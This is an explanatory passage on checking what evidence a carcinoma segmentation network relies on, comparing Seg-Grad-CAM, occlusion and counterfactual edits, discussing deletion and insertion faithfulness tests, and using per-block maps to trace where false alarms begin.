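The carcinoma segmentation network was trained to match outlines drawn by dermatopathologists, but this training doesn't push it to use their reasons for drawing them. Its first map could match an outline closely even if the network recognised the tumour by a feature that no pathologist uses.

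### Methods that look for the evidence

*Seg-Grad-CAM*, the attribution method that Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) introduced in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, looks for the evidence behind a chosen pixel or region. For the follicle, it would add up the tumour scores $y_{rs}$ of all pixels in the marked region $M$ and measure how each feature channel $A^k$ at a chosen layer affects the total:

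$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \sum_{(r,s)\in M} y_{rs}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the layer, so $\alpha_k$ is the channel's average effect. Averaging can hide evidence. If the score's gradient with respect to a channel is 0.4 at half of the positions and −0.4 at the other half, the average is 0 and the channel disappears from the heatmap. A later variant, Seg-XRes-CAM, avoids this by keeping the gradients at different positions separate.

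Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score falls. A counterfactual edit changes only one property of the image, such as the colour of the cell nuclei.

| Method | What it could show about the follicle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | which places had features that raised the tumour score | averaging can cancel evidence, and the heatmap is as coarse as the chosen layer |
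| Occlusion | whether the score depends on the centre, the edge or the surroundings | the covered area may itself look strange to the network |
| Counterfactual edit | whether colour, arrangement or surroundings mattered | someone has to guess the property and edit it realistically |

Only the counterfactual edit tests a particular reason why the network marked a region. An experimenter could lighten the follicle's nuclei without moving them, rearrange the fence-like outer row of cells without changing its colour, or paste the follicle into different tissue. If the tumour probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2 when the nuclei were lightened but barely changed after the other edits, the network was probably relying on colour. Seg-Grad-CAM and occlusion can highlight the outer row without showing whether its colour or arrangement mattered.

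### How faithful are these methods?

Papers often judge an attribution map by whether it highlights a sensible place. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), for example, uses Grad-CAM to assess whether a brain-tumour network bases its segmentation on clinically plausible regions. It rescales each patch's heatmap from 0 to 1 before joining the patches, so a patch with very little evidence can look as bright as one with a lot.

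A better test, called a deletion test, removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores those pixels. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* applied both tests to three segmentation networks on two sets of everyday photographs. In the deletion test, it replaced the top-ranked fifth of the pixels inside each object with an average value.

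Occlusion did best on deletion, while Seg-XRes-CAM was faster and the most stable under small changes to the image. A combination of the two beat both gradient methods on deletion in every completed run that compared them, but Seg-Grad-CAM did best on insertion.

The deletion result is limited evidence for occlusion, because the method builds its map by covering pixels and the test also covers pixels. The benchmark also penalises sensitivity to highly ranked pixels outside the object, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep a heatmap on its target. But if a network recognises the liver partly by the ribs, an accurate map should highlight the ribs, and it would score worse for doing so. For the follicle, evidence in the surrounding tissue is one of the things an investigator would most want to find.

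A deletion test's result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. A black square or a blurred patch can change a network's output because it looks unusual, even if the original pixels mattered little. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, two methods consistently did best on deletion, but which one ranked first varied with the replacement.

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found that a more convincing map can be less faithful. On foot ulcers, Grad-CAM placed more of its heatmap on the wound than attention rollout, which follows a transformer's attention through its layers. But attention rollout scored higher when the result of deleting each map's top pixels was subtracted from the result of restoring them, averaging −0.069 against Grad-CAM's −0.116 over 200 images. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.038). Both averages were negative,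 whereas a good map should score above zero because restoring its top pixels helps the network and deleting them hurts it.

Attribution maps are therefore useful for suggesting explanations but not reliable enough to confirm them. None of these comparisons covers counterfactual edits. The main weakness of such edits is that we may learn little from an unrealistic image about how the network handles real ones.

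### Finding the block where an error first appears

Intermediate maps can narrow down where in the network to look for a cause. The carcinoma team could display all five maps for each of the 30 healthy sections that the final output wrongly labelled as tumour. If the first map already marks a follicle, they should examine the encoder, the first decoder block and the training examples. If the mark first appears in the fourth map, they should examine the fine detail that arrives through the skip connections.

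The published accuracy figures suggest that most of these errors begin early. The first block's specificity of 0.961 corresponds to about 33 false alarms, compared with 30 for the final output. If both outputs mostly mark the same sections by mistake, changing the later blocks would probably prevent few of the errors.

The same check would help with missed tumours. In one published example, the network assigned a raised probability to a large area of tumour, but the largest region above the 0.60 threshold was 544 µm², or about two grid cells in the first map. The five maps would show whether the probability was low from the start or fell in a later block. A low probability in the first map would suggest weak evidence in the early features, and a later fall would suggest that some of the added detail lowered the probability.

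An error may originate in an earlier block than the one whose map first shows it. For example, a mistake in the third map may already have been present in the second block's features, in a direction that the second head ignores. Testing this would require intervening on the features.

Attribution methods also work well with auxiliary heads, because each head produces a score to explain at its own depth. The team could cover the tissue around the follicle and record the follicle's tumour score in every map. If the follicle were then no longer marked as tumour in the first map but still marked in the final one, the later blocks would be using other evidence for the wrong label, perhaps fine detail inside the follicle.
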